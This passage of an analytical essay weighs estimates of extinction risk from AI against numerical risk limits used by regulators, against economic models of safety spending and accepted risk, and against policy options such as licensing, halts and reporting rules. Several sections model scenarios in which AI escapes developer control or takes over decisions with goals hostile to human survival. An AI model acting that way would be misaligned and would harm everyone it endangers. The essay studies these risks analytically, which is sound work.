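Deaths in one large accident may also deserve more weight than the same number of separate deaths. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed giving deaths soon after an accident this extra weight, using a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, 100 deaths in one accident count as much as 251 separate deaths, and the death of all eight billion people counts about 96 times as much as eight billion separate deaths. The superforecasters' 390,000 expected deaths a year would then count as about 37 million. The commission eventually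 adopted two numerical goals, which both concern individual risk and don't include this weighting.

Extinction also differs from road deaths in that nobody would be left to recover or learn from it. HSE asks for stricter precautions when an uncertain hazard could do irreversible harm or affect future generations. It also believes society rejects some hazards because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". This is the closest any of these regulators comes to a rule about extinction, but HSE attaches no number to it. Taken literally, it would forbid anything with any chance of ending humanity, so there would be no need to estimate the probability.

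### Whether the comparison is fair

Defenders of AI development could object that regulators apply their limits to hazards they understand. A benzene risk estimate combines measured emissions, the number of people living nearby and data on how the chemical causes cancer, while the 0.38% estimate is the median of 88 people's opinions.

Regulators disagree about what to do when the evidence is weak. The EPA gives a numerical risk less weight if the evidence is thin. It would take a 1 in 10,000 risk from a known human carcinogen more seriously than the same figure for a chemical that has caused cancer only in a few animal tests. HSE tends to do the opposite, asking for stricter measures as uncertainty increases. ONR allows its inspectors to concentrate on how bad an accident could be when its probability is poorly known. A skeptic can cite the EPA's approach to justify discounting the superforecasters'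 estimate, but would find little support in either British agency's approach.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s advice to aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains that so many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation that the probability of the different scenarios cannot be determined. For evacuation equipment, the agency therefore requires particular design features or proof of reliability instead of its usual probability analysis. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring, for example, a tested way to shut a system down. Such a rule would not depend on anyone's p(doom), though the regulator would still have to decide how much spending the rule justified.

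A second objection is that these limits usually apply to one plant, one reactor or one aircraft, while the superforecasters were estimating the risk from all AI. If five companies contributed equally to the 0.38% risk they estimated, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the upper British limit. But judging each company separately understates the danger, because every AI company that could cause extinction endangers the same eight billion people, whereas chemical plants in different towns mostly endanger different people. Ten AI companies that each imposed a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year would all comply with the limit, but together they would expose everyone to twice the limit.

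The remaining objection is that people tolerate risks from industry because they want the jobs, electricity and cheaper goods it provides. HSE notes that electricity kills about 1 in a million people a year but saves many more by providing light, heat and power for life-support machines. AI might similarly save more lives than it endangers, for instance by speeding up medical research. HSE considers such benefits when a risk falls between its two lines, as the superforecasters' estimate does. It normally doesn't consider them above the upper line, so under the British framework someone who puts the risk at 3% normally couldn't use AI's benefits to defend it.

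American regulators separate the two questions more strictly. In 1987, a federal court ruled that the EPA must decide what level of risk is acceptable on health grounds alone. The agency may consider costs only afterwards, when it decides whether to reduce the risk further. At plants that make ethylbenzene and styrene, two industrial chemicals, the EPA put the highest individual risk of cancer at 2 in 100,000 and expected one case every 300 years. It checked the risk against a limit, then considered further controls, which would have cost about $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1%. That works out at more than $6 billion for each case prevented, and the EPA did not require the controls.

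None of these limits is absolute. HSE calls its numbers guidelines that inspectors should interpret with common sense. The EPA's 1 in 10,000 is a presumption that other evidence can override. The NRC does not license reactors on the basis of its goals alone, and neither ONR's framework nor the FAA's advice has the force of law. An existing nuclear plant may keep running above ONR's upper limit for a while if its operator shows that nothing more can reasonably be done in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. So if an estimate of AI risk exceeds one of these limits, a regulator would demand a very good explanation but would not necessarily shut the industry down.

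### Numerical limits for AI

AI laws mostly define a catastrophe by its size, without limiting how probable it can be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law counts only certain kinds of incidents, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

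SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths matches the size of accident for which HSE has a limit, but HSE also specifies how often such an accident may happen. SB 53 lets each developer decide what counts as a "material" risk. Two companies that put the annual chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 could both say they were managing catastrophic risk responsibly.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on such thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), published the month of the French summit, recommends that thresholds reflect both the likelihood and the severity of an outcome, with a margin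 of safety for errors in the estimates. It deliberately does not set the thresholds itself. One reason for caution is that estimates for new or very rare catastrophes tend to span a wide range, which makes it hard to tell whether a company is above or below a particular threshold.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set a numerical limit anyway, through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. They would eventually like it to combine probability and severity, for example as a maximum chance per year of causing a given amount of economic damage. Until that is possible, they would accept a limit on the probability of a scenario described in words. As an illustration, they give a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Regulators in other industries argue about risks thousands of times smaller.

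Since nobody can measure such a probability directly, Campos and colleagues propose translating the limit into things developers can test. Experts would break a disaster into steps and estimate how much a given ability would raise the probability of each. They might estimate, for example, that once a model can complete a certain hacking task, criminals become 10 percentage points more likely to plant malicious software in a large company. The ability to complete that task would then serve as a warning sign. Once a model had it, the developer would have to show that its safeguards can keep the overall risk under the limit, and stop development or deployment until they can.

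This would force developers to state how much danger they accept, but the risk estimate would still depend on experts' judgments about each step. Carlsmith's six-step estimate had the same structure, and he put one step at 40% while Thorstad put it at 0.1%. A developer whose experts thought like Thorstad would pass a test that one with more worried experts would fail. For the limit to be meaningful, regulators would first have to choose the experts, or at least the method for combining their answers.

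Companies have made little progress toward such limits. In 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set one. Later that year, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Some also judged their risk relative to their competitors', which would let the whole industry become more dangerous without any company breaking its own rules.

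The scores reflect what companies have written down, so a firm could be more careful in practice than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) still listed how to decide which risks are acceptable among the field's unsolved problems.

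If regulators copied a numerical limit from another industry, it could allow more risk from AI than the superforecasters expect. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of extinction from all AI would permit a cumulative risk of about 0.8% by 2100, twice the superforecasters' median. People who cite the safety of planes and reactors to argue for strict rules on AI would probably find that much too lenient. A limit of 1 in a million a year would permit less than 0.01% by 2100, about a fiftieth of the superforecasters' median, although by their figures the risk from AI would not exceed the annual limit until after 2030.

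## What economic models say a low estimate is worth

Economists assess the low estimates by asking how much people would pay to remove the risk. Their usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. This is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, and removing a risk of death that large is worth $38,000 per person at that rate, a little under half of annual US GDP per person. Removing the skeptics' 0.12% risk is worth at most $12,000, and removing Thorstad's one-in-five-million risk is worth $2.

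Even $2 for each of 340 million Americans would come to about $680 million. By comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

The $38,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. It also isn't adjusted for when extinction might happen. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2050 at only 0.03%, and removing that part of the risk is worth $3,000. Most of the remaining $35,000 depends on the risk after 2050, when many of today's adults will have died of other causes. Counting it in full means giving weight to people who are now very young or not yet born.

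### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%, and Americans in effect spent 4% of GDP to limit it by cutting back economic activity. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with 0.44% mortality.

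The comparison shows that people will pay heavily to avoid a risk of this size once they can see it. It is weaker evidence of what the money would achieve. Staying at home slows a virus, but nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI.

Jones therefore makes effectiveness part of his model. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years, after which a one-time disaster either kills everyone or doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

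*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption. Jones guesses that effectiveness is at least 0.01. At that minimum and a 1% risk, the best spending is about 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. With the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%, it is about 0.7%.

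In reality effectiveness isn't fixed, because each extra dollar does less than the one before. In the main version of the full model, no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP removes half of that half. An initial risk of 1% would therefore fall to 0.75%. These are the resulting shares of GDP to spend every year for ten years:

| Risk of extinction within ten years | Best spending on safety |
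|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.38% | 5.3% |
| 0.24% or less | nothing |

Jones reports the first three results, and the others come from solving his equation with the same assumptions. The best amount to spend is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, as is the case with the skeptics' 0.12%. It is also zero for the superforecasters if their own timing is used, because the 5.3% assumes that the whole 0.38% risk falls within the next ten years.

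But these shares are too high for the value of life they start from, because the model counts ten years of spending as if it cost people only one year's worth of consumption. At a 1% risk, Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. Lowering a person's risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life, but on Jones's assumptions it costs a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person. If all ten years of costs are counted, the best level of spending is zero for any risk below about 2.4%, ten times the threshold in the table.

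The lower threshold of 0.24% would be right if spending were ten times as effective as Jones assumes, so that spending a tenth of a year's GDP removed half of the removable risk. The best level of spending would then be about 2% of GDP a year if the risk were 1%, and 0.7% of GDP if the risk were 0.38%. Jones doesn't derive the effectiveness of spending from data, and it is hard to see what data anyone could use.

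To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he concluded that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". But the simulations use the same accounting as the main model, so they also overstate the best level of spending. They are also a poor guide for skeptics, because they draw the risk evenly from the range 0% to 2%, and four-fifths of that range is above 0.38%.

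The case for spending smaller sums is stronger. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. Removing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would be worth $38,000 to each American, or about $13 trillion in total, so spending $100 billion once would be worthwhile if it removed just 0.8% of that risk. The first few billion dollars might achieve much more than the model allows, since a small field can start with its cheapest and most promising ideas. A result of zero in the model is therefore a reason not to undertake a national mobilization, but it is hardly a reason not to fund research.

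Jones's main model gives no weight to future people. He also tries adding one future generation as large as today's population, with each life worth twice the average American's remaining life. This triples what is at stake and raises the best level of spending at a 1% risk from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The lowest risk that justifies any spending falls from 0.24% to 0.08% in Jones's accounting, or from 2.4% to 0.8% if all ten years of costs count. The skeptics' 0.12% would therefore justify some spending, but only under Jones's accounting.

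The discount rate, which reduces the weight of later benefits, matters less. Raising it from Jones's 1% a year to 3% would move the threshold only from 0.24% to 0.29%. The curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, doesn't affect the threshold, because Jones takes the value of life directly from government practice. Curvature only limits how much it is worth spending when the risk is above the threshold.

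### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Another way to reduce the risk is not to build the technology, but people would then lose its benefits. Jones examined this choice in a 2024 paper, assuming that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but bring a one-time chance of killing everyone. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, as under logarithmic utility, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption and have a great deal to lose by dying.

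If AI also halved death rates, even people with strongly curved utility should accept a risk of about 25%, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from AI or from a disease such as cancer. All these results assume a choice between taking the gamble and living without the extra growth. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends the model, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if society can pause to work on safety, or if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

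In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare two similar futures. In one, humans keep making the important decisions, and this holds growth to 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and growth could reach 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. If *W*₀ is total welfare in the slow future and *W*₁ is total welfare in the fast one when nothing goes wrong, a planner acting for humanity should take the gamble only if

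(1 − *p*) × *W*₁ > *W*₀, which means *p* < 1 − *W*₀ / *W*₁.

With growth of 30%, the highest acceptable risks are:

| Curvature of utility | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Curvature matters a great deal because, when it is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise welfare past a certain ceiling. The fast future then can't be much better than a comfortable present. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3%. With those values, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%, although one passage of the paper misprints it as 0.0028%.

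The effect of the discount rate depends on when extinction would come. With logarithmic utility, a more patient planner should accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because they care more about the centuries of abundance that would follow if the gamble succeeded. If extinction would come later, a more patient planner should be less willing to accept it. At a utility curvature of 1.5, a planner who discounts at 3% would accept certain extinction in exchange for fast growth if the extinction were at least 196 years away. At 1%, it would have to be at least 613 years away. Without any discounting, no date would be late enough, because an endless future has infinite value.

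It is tempting to put the 0.28% beside the superforecasters' 0.38% and conclude that their estimate is just too high to justify building the technology. But the superforecasters' figure includes the chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, whereas the 0.28% applies after AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the difference with a scenario that matches the 0.38%. It has a 20% chance that AI able to do every job arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, a 10% chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and a 10% chance that good goals later go wrong and can't be corrected:

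0.2 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.38%.

In this scenario, the risk once AI has taken over is 19%. The four probabilities are the economists' own guesses, not the superforecasters' estimates. A better comparison is the superforecasters' median estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. That is nearly four times the highest acceptable risk at a curvature of 1.5, but far below the 45% that is acceptable with logarithmic utility. The highest acceptable risk equals 1% at a curvature of about 1.4, so a small change in the curvature, which is uncertain, can change whether the risk is acceptable.

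The 0.28% limit also depends on how good life already is. The utility formula measures consumption in multiples of the minimum people need to survive. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, people would then already enjoy more than 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could bring, so growth could add very little. If present consumption is only 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 6%, and the superforecasters' 1% estimate would no longer rule out building the technology.

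Growiec and Prettner also ask what society should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. They use logarithmic utility here because it gives lower answers, and find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid an immediate 10% risk of extinction. They conclude that even LeCun's low estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption.

The conclusion about LeCun doesn't follow. It rests on a risk of about 2% after AI has taken over, but the scenario that represents his view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance, so the overall risk is 0.01%. By the paper's formula, removing an immediate risk of 0.01% is worth about 0.2% of consumption a year. Removing the superforecasters' 0.38% would be worth about 7.6% if the whole risk were immediate. Both figures are for removing the risk completely, and the formula doesn't account for whether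 spending could achieve that.

Low estimates therefore support paying for safety much more strongly than giving up growth. With logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, a planner who faced an immediate 0.38% risk should give up 7.6% of consumption every year to remove it. If the only way to avoid the risk were to give up the fast-growth future, the same planner should accept it, and would accept a risk as high as 45%. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and present consumption as high as the paper assumes, the planner should give up the fast-growth future to avoid the 0.38% risk.

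Extinction risk may also warrant more caution than an equal risk of death to each individual. Growiec and Prettner point out that when some people die, others live on and have children, so humanity can survive a great deal of individual risk but not everyone dying at once. An ordinary value of life, or a curvature estimated from how individuals behave, doesn't capture this difference. Growiec and Prettner suggest representing the extra caution with a higher discount rate, but this is a poor substitute because in their own table a higher rate sometimes raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction.

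### Whether to slow science

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) considers a much smaller sacrifice of growth, a one-year pause in science. The danger is engineered viruses rather than AI, but the risk estimates come from the same 2022 tournament as the 0.38%. Clancy supposes that in about 15 years, advances in biology will let small groups design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Pausing science for a year would delay that danger by a year. It would also lower later generations' incomes by about 0.25% and set back progress in health by about seven months. These losses would begin only after about 74 years, the time Clancy allows for discoveries to become technologies and spread around the world.

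Deaths short of extinction don't justify the pause. In the version of the model with more realistic assumptions about health, science remains worthwhile as long as the new danger adds less than about 0.13 percentage points to everyone's annual risk of death. The superforecasters' answers imply an increase of about 0.002 points, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply about 0.04.

Extinction can change the answer. Clancy infers an annual extinction risk of 0.00016%, or 1 in 625,000, from the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.02286%, or 1 in 4,375, from the experts', which is 143 times as high. By the superforecasters' figures, a year of science brings benefits worth about 11 days of the present welfare of everyone on Earth. By the experts' figures it is about 8 days, because more people die in smaller pandemics before they can benefit. The cost is one more year in which humanity could lose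 its entire future. Science is worth that cost only if the value of the future is below a break-even level of roughly

benefit of a year of science / annual extinction risk.

That comes to about 19,000 years of the world's present welfare using the superforecasters' risk estimate, and 95 years using the experts'. In a simpler version of the model, where the health benefits of science are larger and last longer, the break-even levels are about 91,000 and 472 years.

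The discount rate largely determines whether the future is worth more or less than these levels. If the population stays constant and income grows by 1% a year, the future is worth about 130 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.1%, the lowest in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It is worth about 1,750 years at 0.2%, the rate used in another study of research spending. Both values are above the experts' 95 years and far below the superforecasters' 19,000. Anyone who uses a discount rate in this range should therefore want faster science if the superforecasters are right and a pause if the experts are.

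A very large future would make even the superforecasters' risk too high. Clancy gives the example of a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans colonize the galaxy, with a billion times today's population living for billions of years. That chance alone would be worth more than a million years of present welfare. Greater wealth has a much smaller effect because Clancy uses logarithmic utility. If people were ten times as rich, each year would be worth only about 2.2 times as much as now. If the utility function were more curved, higher incomes would add even less, both to the benefits of science and to the value of the future at stake.

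Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. One reason is that the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Another is that the participants most worried about AI also put natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% among the least worried, which suggests that some of them were pessimistic in general. Finally, the median expert forecast in a 2014 study implied 2.75 biological weapons attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one happened.

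This evidence is weak. People can be good at predicting others' opinions without being right about extinction, and if the true expected number of attacks was 2.75, there would still be one or none about a quarter of the time. If we give three-to-one odds in the superforecasters' favor, the weighted average of the two groups' figures is still about 0.006% a year, 36 times what the superforecasters' answers imply. The break-even value of the future then falls to about 480 years, so faster science would be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.1% but not at 0.2%.

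Clancy has two more reasons to favor faster science. The dangerous discoveries may already exist, in which case a pause would come too late, and faster research might produce defenses sooner. Allowing for both, he sees only about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth its extinction risk. He acknowledges that even a 6% chance could outweigh the benefits if the future is valuable enough, but he is reluctant to multiply that chance by the future's value because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

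He recommends pursuing faster science and protection against new dangers at the same time, as separate goals, with more weight on faster science. Measures against engineered viruses only have to be worth their own cost, whereas a pause also has to make up for the income and health that later generations would lose.

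## Whether disagreement about the probability changes what to do

In Clancy's model, the right policy depends on whose risk estimate is correct. Some people who worry about AI doubt that disagreement about p(doom) matters so much. The blogger harsimony argues in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem to be below 1%. Moving from 1% to 99% would not change that ranking. Harsimony doubts that it would change the work either, since people probably need to try as many approaches to alignment as possible, and quickly. Harsimony challenges readers to name a project they would rule out at 1–10% but include at 90–99%.

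One reader compared humanity to a driver whose car has no brakes and is rolling toward a cliff. Once the driver knows the fall is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, a more exact estimate of the odds of surviving it doesn't help.

The argument starts from 1%, which is above the estimates of most skeptics. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration estimated 0.12%, and Thorstad's one in five million is 50,000 times lower than 1%. Part of the argument still holds at 0.38%, because the superforecasters also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, with nuclear war five times less likely. That part doesn't hold at Thorstad's estimate, which is below even the superforecasters' figure for asteroids and other natural causes.

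Ranking the risks also doesn't settle how much to do about the top one. Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities among such risks, told harsimony that he would rather have robust, widely credible estimates of p(doom) than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. He said that budgets depend on these estimates, as does whether some actions do good or harm. A government considering a race to AGI has to weigh the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe against the danger of someone else getting there first. A company has to decide how long to delay a product for safety tests. Harsimony answered that, in a perfect world, a 1% chance of extinction would make governments and companies very cautious, so they wouldn't need a more exact number. That may be true, but it doesn't address the views of people who don't accept the 1% estimate.

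Another reader said that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, but people don't agree on the order of magnitude. Harsimony accepted this as a better way to make the point. This is a large concession, because Thorstad's estimate and the concerned group's 20% differ by six orders of magnitude.

The same reader added that the largest risk may not be the best one to work on, because what matters is how much the work would change it. Harsimony agreed, and argued that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% is as good as cutting it from 99% to 90%. That is correct, because both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival and so have the same expected value. But harsimony's reason, that both make the future ten times as valuable, is wrong. The second cut raises the chance of survival tenfold, from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it only from 90% to 99%. The comparison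 also doesn't extend to someone who puts the risk at 0.12%, because they can gain at most 0.12 points.

### Three actions with prices

Hardly anyone has said which actions become worthwhile at which probabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks for statements such as "racing for AGI makes sense below 2% and is wrong above 10%", and reports finding none. It notes that it was unclear whether Carlsmith's recommendations changed when he raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

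An invented example shows what such thresholds could look like. An action is worth taking when the probability of disaster, times the share of the risk it removes, times the loss, exceeds its cost. Let the loss be the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion. This leaves out foreigners and future generations, and it treats an existential catastrophe as if it killed everyone. The costs and effects of the three actions are guesses:

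- A research program costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk.
- A licensing system costs $500 billion, mostly by delaying products, and removes 5%.
- A one-year halt to AI development costs $3 trillion and removes 10%. The cost is about a tenth of annual US GDP, which would be right if AI were about to raise output by a tenth and the halt put that off for a year.

| Estimate | Research (breaks even at 0.03%) | Licensing (0.29%) | One-year halt (0.88%) |
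|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, 0.00002% | No | No | No |
| Skeptics, 0.12% | Yes | No | No |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI experts in 2022, 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concerned, 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The skeptics and the concerned agree about research and disagree about the other two actions. They will disagree about any action that breaks even at a probability between 0.12% and 20%, a 167-fold range of costs. To remove a tenth of the risk, the skeptics should pay up to about $410 billion and the concerned up to $68 trillion, which is more than two years of US GDP. The larger sum is not a realistic budget, because nobody could pay it and the value of a statistical life is derived from much smaller risks. But the halt costs less than a twentieth of that sum, so the concerned can approve it even if $68 trillion is much too high.

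Thorstad should reject all three actions. Removing 1% of the risk he estimates is worth only $6.8 million, so he could support a small grant if it achieved that reduction, but the research program would have to cost about 1,500 times less.

The answers also depend on guesses about the cost of the halt. The price above leaves out the lives that AI might save. About three million Americans die each year, and if AI would otherwise soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, adding $3 trillion to the price. The halt would then break even at about a 1.8% chance of extinction. A superforecaster who assumes AGI by 2070, and so puts the chance of extinction at 1%, should accept the halt at the original price but reject it at the higher one.

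The example supports Shulman's view of what a credible estimate would be worth. Suppose a government thinks the skeptics and the concerned are equally likely to be right. Its average estimate is about 10%, so it orders the halt. If it learned beforehand that the skeptics were right, it would cancel the halt, saving $3 trillion but giving up safety benefits worth about $0.4 trillion. Since there is an even chance of this net saving of about $2.6 trillion, finding out who is right is worth about $1.3 trillion. No study could settle the question with certainty, but one that slightly reduced the uncertainty could still be worth billions.

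### Actions that add risk

All three actions so far can only reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose instead that enforcing the halt adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from other causes, for instance by making a war between great powers more likely. If *q* is the added risk, the halt is worth its cost only when

(*p* × *r* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The halt removes a tenth of the risk from AI. For the concerned, that is 2 percentage points, so the 0.1 points of other risk it adds hardly matter. For the skeptics, it is 0.012 points, so the halt makes extinction more likely and they should refuse it even if it were free. With these numbers, the halt does harm whenever the risk from AI is below 1%. Between 1% and about 1.9%, it makes people safer but costs too much, and above that it is worthwhile. This illustrates Shulman's point that estimates determine whether an action does good or harm. On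 Thorstad's estimate, even a measure that eliminated the risk from AI would do harm if it added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from something else.

The level of p(doom) matters much less if the action makes AI more dangerous. If careful companies stop and careless ones overtake them, the risk rises in proportion to its earlier level, so the halt is harmful whether p(doom) was 0.12% or 20%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A skeptic and a worried researcher could both reject a unilateral halt for that reason, even if they disagree about p(doom).

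### Whether acting on a small chance is a Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, meaning that it lets a tiny chance of a vast loss dictate what people do. Thornley judges this by the chance of making a difference, not by p(doom), and thinks that chance is high enough to justify the work. The reasons given are that the outcome still seems open and that almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because knowing someone who knows a president is very different from being able to change the president's mind. One reader replied that the people he knew who wouldn't donate to AI safety mostly doubted that their money could influence the outcome, so they already agreed with Thornley about which probability matters.

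In the invented example, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should think the research program has a one-in-83,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. An airline's pre-flight briefing that removes a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a crash, and nobody calls the briefing a Pascal's mugging. The program is 120 times more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the briefing is to prevent a crash.

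A government deciding whether to fund the program should look at the chance for the whole program, not each researcher's share of it. If 5,000 researchers carry out the program, each one's share is about one in 400 million, which resembles the odds in Pascal's mugging. Individual shares become this small in any joint effort with enough people, including elections, which depend on people voting even though a single voter almost never decides the result.

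The accusation fits Thorstad's estimate better. At one in five million, the program has a one-in-500-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a loss of $3.4 quadrillion is not large enough to justify spending $10 billion. Counting future people would enlarge the loss. If they outnumber the living by a million to one and their lives count equally, the halt breaks even at about one in 110 million, so Thorstad should support it, as should almost everyone else except the superforecasters who gave the lowest answers. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future people, and evidence about AI can hardly change it.

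Some people distrust multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of deaths even when the probability is well above one in five million. One forum participant, who suspected that p(doom) was below 0.1%, thought anyone with an estimate that low should be nervous about using it literally, because they probably can't tell whether the right number is 0.09% or several orders of magnitude lower. The same person thought anyone who really believes the probability is 1% should side with the people who are worried, since 1% of eight billion is 80 million expected deaths.

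Even if a forecaster can't tell such small probabilities apart, that doesn't justify treating them as zero. A forecaster who gives even odds to 0.09% and one in a million gets an average of about 0.045%, which is still above the research program's break-even probability. To go much lower, they need a reason to think 0.09% is unlikely to be right. Thorstad believes he has one. He objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people defend an implausible claim about the future by saying that it must deserve at least some modest probability. He wants extensive arguments for such a probability. A critic answered that people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that several of Thorstad's own assumptions seemed extreme.

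### Reporting rules, licenses and a ban

The cheapest measures now in law mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires leading AI companies to publish documents on how they follow best practices for safety, according to TechBriefly (2025). It also gives them a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

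Nobody has shown how much such rules reduce the risk of extinction, but we can calculate how large a reduction would justify their cost. If they cost the industry $200 million over ten years, then on the skeptics' estimate of the risk they would break even by removing one part in 20,000 of it. On Thorstad's estimate they would have to remove nearly 30%, which is far more than paperwork requirements can be expected to achieve.

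Thorstad could still support the rules to prevent smaller disasters, even if p(doom) were zero. The superforecasters in the 2026 panel gave such a disaster a 70% chance by the end of 2050. If it does $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $70 billion, and the rules pay for themselves if they prevent 0.3% of that loss.

Reporting rules also seem to pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, that a policy should help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A ban on releasing certain models probably doesn't. Newport's p(doom) is negligible, yet he demands that companies abandon long-running unsupervised agents, which goes well beyond disclosure. So people with low estimates of extinction risk can consistently support quite strict rules, as long as the rules impose little burden or prevent other harms.

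Monitoring is also useful to skeptics because it could show them that they are wrong. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop later AI systems on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Froolow, who reworked Carlsmith's model to allow for uncertainty about each step, similarly argued that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. He also recommended that they prepare a separate strategy for each world instead of a single strategy for the average.

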